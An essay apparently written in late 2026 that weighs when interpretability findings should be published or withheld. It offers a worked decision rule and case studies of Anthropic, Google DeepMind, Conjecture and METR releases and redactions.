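*S* × (1 − *r*ₛ) > *C* × (1 − *r*꜀)

- *S* and *C* are the expected months of safety and capability progress that the finding would bring.
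- *r*ₛ is the chance that safety researchers would soon have had the finding anyway.
- *r*꜀ is the same chance for capability researchers.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A finding is worth one month of safety progress. It has a 10% chance of bringing one month of capability progress and a 1% chance of bringing 25 months, like the imagined superposition breakthrough:

*C* = 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 0.35 months

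Both chances of independent discovery are 50%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Safety gain (months) | Capability gain (months) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.18 | Publish |
| Safety value falls to half a month | 0.25 | 0.18 | Publish |
| Safety researchers' chance of finding it anyway rises to 70% | 0.30 | 0.18 | Publish |
| Capability researchers' chance of finding it anyway falls to 30% | 0.50 | 0.25 | Publish |
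| Chance of a 25-month gain falls to 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.06 | Publish |
| Chance of a 25-month gain rises to 5% | 0.50 | 0.68 | Withhold |

The result depends mostly on the small chance of a very large capability gain. The decision changes if that chance exceeds 3.6%, and a researcher can easily misjudge the probability of something that has never happened by a factor of five. The safety estimate would have to fall to about a third of its starting value to change the decision.

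The chances that companies (*r*꜀) and safety researchers (*r*ₛ) would discover a finding independently affect the decision to publish only if the two chances differ. If both are 50%, or both are 90%, they cancel out, although less is at stake at 90%. Agents that help everyone equally therefore make the decision less important without changing it. If they help companies more than safety researchers, *r*꜀ rises faster than *r*ₛ and the rule favours publishing more strongly.

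Some people would weigh the two sides differently. Those who expect great benefits from AI would count some of the capability progress as a gain. Someone who gives a month of lost time twice the weight of a month of safety progress would withhold the finding once the chance of a 25-month gain exceeded 1.6%.

The rule also applies to sharing a finding only within a trusted circle. In the last row of the table, where open publication does net harm, a circle that provided 30% of the safety gain would contribute 0.15 months. If a leak would give an AI developer the finding but leave most safety researchers without it, the expected harm is 0.68 months times the chance of a leak. Sharing with the circle is then better than telling no one only if that chance is below about 22%. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking the finding per year, a circle of 25 people has about a 22% chance of a leak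 within a year.

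## What research groups have released and held back

A research group can decide separately whether to share an idea, the code that implements it, and anything it has trained with that code. Sharing more of these saves outsiders more work.

| What the group shares | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing (internal use only) | Guess from the group's products |
| A draft, with chosen reviewers | Rely on the reviewers' judgement |
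| A paper without code | Rebuild the method and try it on other models |
| A paper with code | Run the method on open-weight models |
| Code and trained components for open models | Use the method at once, without paying for training |

Companies often release some parts of a piece of work and hold back others. Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6 drew on sparse autoencoder features, but even a short conversation can activate thousands of them. In June 2026 Anthropic described a variant that averages the activations over a whole turn, which leaves far fewer features to read. A judge model chose the new features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time, though they were less useful for identifying the right turn out of ten (74% against 95%). The published experiments use Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, so outsiders got the method but not Claude's features.

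### Circuit-tracing tools

Since December 2021, Anthropic has published its work on transformer circuits on its own website. Architecture designers could use the papers on induction heads without special software. They took the idea and wrote their own tests.

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, is harder to copy. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features that imitates the feed-forward parts of a model. Each feature reads the input to one layer and helps predict the output of that layer and all later ones. They then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, which shows how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the model's answer. Anthropic's main examples came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are private, so outsiders couldn't repeat them. Two months later, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released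 an open library that traces circuits in open models.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports an outside test of circuit tracing. Goodfire trained its own transcoder on GPT-2 small, wrote its own code for the graphs and displayed them with Anthropic's open interface. The test prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Other researchers had already worked out by hand how certain neurons do this.

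Goodfire found the expected features for large numbers and some unexpected ones for odd and even numbers. But the most influential feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90, whereas the neurons in the earlier account adjust to the starting year. Goodfire concluded that the method finds real structure but may divide up a computation differently from the model. This matters to anyone planning to edit a model based on such a graph, and Goodfire could discover it because Anthropic had described the method in detail.

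Anthropic uses attribution graphs to study worrying behaviour in its models. No developer is publicly known to have used these graphs to make a model more capable.

### Gemma Scope

In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. They cover every layer of the two smaller models and contain over 30 million features. A successor for the Gemma 3 models followed in December 2025.

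Outsiders have used Gemma Scope mostly to test interpretability methods and to study safety problems. AxBench used it in showing that prompting beats steering with features. Javier Ferrando and colleagues used it to find features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a place. Steering with these features could make the model refuse to answer questions about a famous person, or invent facts about someone who doesn't exist. Such findings could help reduce invented facts, which would also improve products. But there is no public evidence that Gemma Scope has made a leading model more capable.

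Training the autoencoders took more than 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which a large AI company can pay for but a university can't easily. The autoencoders also work only on the models they were trained on, so they are of no direct use to a rival with a different model. Releasing trained components for open models therefore helps academics and small safety groups much more than it helps the companies that Hobbhahn and Chan worried about.

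In May 2026 Anthropic released trained versions of its natural language autoencoders for Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 models.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a cheap way to read what a model is disposed to say but hasn't yet said. The logit lens converts the vector *h* at a middle layer directly into token predictions, whereas the Jacobian lens first translates it into the form it would have at the final layer. According to *jacobian-lens*, the published code, the calculation is:

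lens(*h*) = unembed(*J h*), *J* = average of ∂*h*(final) ÷ ∂*h*

Each entry of the matrix *J* is the average effect that a small change in one entry of *h* has on one entry of the final vector. The average covers many texts, and both the current position and later ones, so it also captures words the model may output later. "Unembed" is the model's last step, which turns a vector into a score for every token.

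Suppose each vector has two entries, which in the final layer stand for "Paris" and "France", in that order. A middle layer contains *h* = (3, 1), so the logit lens ranks "Paris" first. If *J* has the rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), then *J h* = (2, 3), and the Jacobian lens ranks "France" first. The rankings differ because the middle layer arranges the two concepts differently from the final layer.

Before publishing its global workspace paper, Anthropic showed it to outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues, and it later published their commentaries. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic in late May and early June 2026, and the paper changed partly in response. Neel Nanda repeated some of the findings on an open-weight model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he expects the lens to have some limited practical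 uses, such as suggesting explanations of odd behaviour during an audit. These reviewers were checking whether the claims were right, and there is no sign that Anthropic also asked them whether the method could speed up capability research.

Anthropic released the paper on 6 July, according to *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026). It released the code as a reference version, which it doesn't maintain or accept contributions to. Anthropic's *headvis*, a tool for viewing attention heads, has the same terms. But the lens's licence, which is Apache 2.0 according to Festyve's *jspace-lenses*, allows anyone to change and reuse the code, so outsiders worked on their own copies.

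The developer of *JLence* believed that no code was public and rebuilt the method from its description, in a few hundred lines, on a Mac. Withholding the code would therefore have delayed a determined engineer by only days. The main benefit of releasing it was to give people something to check their own versions against. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports near-perfect agreement with a published lens (a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction). Festyve's independent version agreed less well, with similarities between 0.66 and 0.98 depending on the layer.

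A forum post soon introduced the R-lens, which changes how the calculation passes backwards through the model and works better than the J-lens in early layers. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers both lenses for eight models. In October, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme combined the R-lens with a further change to make the J++ lens. The J-lens gives every text position equal weight, although some positions add mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each matrix, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. Anthropic reports that the J++ lens more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The project released its code and trained lenses.

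The same month, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explained which concepts the lens tends to find. The lens is more likely to find directions whose effects stay consistent across positions in the text, so it can more easily miss a concept with less consistent effects. Auditors who rely on the lens need to know this. Anthropic got the analysis from outside researchers within about three months. Nobody has publicly reported using the lens to make a model more capable.

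### Rules for holding findings back

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published the best-known policy for withholding research in July 2022. Its purpose is to avoid spreading ideas that could speed up the development of powerful AI. The policy classes each project as secret, private or public. Only named people may know about a secret project, and only staff and selected outsiders may know about a private one.

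Despite its secrecy policy, Conjecture published an important result in December 2022, an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge on recovering features with sparse autoencoders. It appeared about ten months before Anthropic's paper made the method popular. Sparse autoencoders are the closest thing so far to the breakthrough on superposition that Hobbhahn and Chan feared, but they have not led to a tenfold reduction in compute. Outsiders don't know what Conjecture kept secret, so they can't tell whether the policy prevented any harm.

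The large companies have stated only general rules:

- Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research aimed at making AI better at all sorts of tasks. It classed interpretability as safety research.
- Google DeepMind introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025.
- OpenAI's charter of 2018 predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and that sharing safety research would become more important.

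None of these gives researchers guidance on what to do with an interpretability result that also saves compute. OpenAI's 2024 release is one example of a compromise. OpenAI described a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4 and published the code, but released trained autoencoders only for GPT-2 small.

### The METR redactions

Anthropic let METR see data on Anthropic's research speed and publish conclusions, but kept the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could say that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said it had seen but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

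The November report omitted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers were worse off than they had been with earlier redactions. In 2025, METR reviewed a report on sabotage risk and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. After METR evaluated GPT-5, its researcher Lucas Sato listed the redacted material, which included some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review.

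METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. A second reading by outsiders is most useful when evidence is this ambiguous. The missing material also includes information needed to estimate interpretability's share of the acceleration. Figures on algorithmic progress would put an upper limit on that share, and the bottleneck analysis might show whether savings in compute are now worth more than savings in labour. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

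Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and judged this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two versions are consistent, but the public one would have reassured readers more because it left out the estimate and the uncertainty around it.

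Three weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that information about compute and training is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators would get deep access because the public can't. The commercial concern has some merit, since a rival that knew which changes had worked could copy them. A single summary figure would help a rival much less, but outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material consisted of such figures.

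Before the redactions, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers should be able to judge the evidence themselves instead of trusting an evaluator, because otherwise they can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She also notes that AI companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. But a detailed account of how a company trains and monitors its models can teach rivals about capability as well as safety, so the conflict between openness and secrecy is hard to avoid.

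In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons against publishing the report don't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private. He is right, provided the committee can keep it confidential, because sharing it with a few more trusted readers would reveal little to rivals. The public would still have to rely on those readers' judgement.

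### What the public record leaves out

Companies have the strongest reason to withhold the findings that improved their products, so the public record may understate how much interpretability has improved AI capabilities.

Suppose a company makes 20 findings about its models' internals, and four of them improve a product. It publishes one of those four and 12 of the other 16. Outsiders then see that one of the 13 published findings, or 8%, improved a product, while the true share for all 20 is 20%.

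Academics have the opposite incentive, because a finding that makes a model faster is easier to publish than one that doesn't. They seldom publish failed attempts to use a finding, and they tend to credit an explanation for gains that came from trial and error. So each published case may look better than it deserves, even while companies keep their best cases private.

Open-weight models provide a partial check on what closed companies may be holding back, because anyone can inspect their architectures. Alibaba, Xiaomi and Moonshot have also published experiments on which design choices helped. Interpretability contributed to the gates, learned sinks and delta-rule layers in their models, but seldom a great deal. Hidden gains at closed companies could be larger, particularly at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose interpretability teams can study the companies' strongest models. The gains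 would have to be much larger to change the overall conclusion, and outsiders can't rule out that they are.

### Two releases compared

Publishing the Jacobian lens is easy to justify, because it fails the first of the three tests for a capability gain: no known design came from it. The induction-head research is a contested case, since James Payor thought that publishing it had probably done harm. It did guide the design of H3, but only H3's short convolution spread widely, and today's hybrid models would very probably have come soon anyway.

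The table applies the decision rule from the previous section. All the inputs are rough guesses.

| | Jacobian lens | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress from the finding | 1 month | 1 month |
| Chance that safety researchers would soon have had it anyway | 50% | 30% |
| Capability progress from the finding | 0.1 months | 2 months |
| Chance that capability researchers would soon have had it anyway | 50% | 80% |
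| Net safety gain | 0.50 months | 0.70 months |
| Net capability gain | 0.05 months | 0.40 months |

The rule would favour withholding the lens only if it were worth ten times as much to capability researchers. For induction heads, changing either of two guesses could reverse the result. The rule favours publishing only if capability researchers had more than a 65% chance of making the same progress without the paper. Earlier work on delta-rule layers and short convolutions suggests that they did, but a careful researcher in December 2021 might have guessed 50%, which would have favoured withholding. The rule would also narrowly favour withholding if the safety value was only half a month. This is possible because no safety method in use at a leading company is publicly known to depend on induction heads.

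### Which findings merit review before release

Most interpretability results don't need a capability review. Replications, dictionaries for open models, studies of circuits in small models, and theories of existing tools have so far been of little use to capability researchers. Withholding them would mainly hurt people who lack the resources to redo the work.

A short review before publication makes sense for a finding that points to a specific change in architecture or training, especially if the change has already saved compute at more than one model size. The attention gate was one such finding. Tools that have diagnosed a training fault in a leading model are a harder case because they are also among the most useful for safety. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an example, but a long delay in releasing them would have achieved little because activation oracles had already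 been public for five months. For misbehaviour detectors, keeping the test cases private is usually enough.

Outside experts did much of their review of the Jacobian lens within a few weeks, and a capability review could run alongside that kind of check. It would need different reviewers, because interpretability researchers are good at finding mistakes in a paper, but people who design models are more likely to notice that a result would make training cheaper. Most model designers work for AI developers, so a cautious group would have to look for academics or former employees. It would also have to set a date after which it publishes unless someone has given a specific reason not to.
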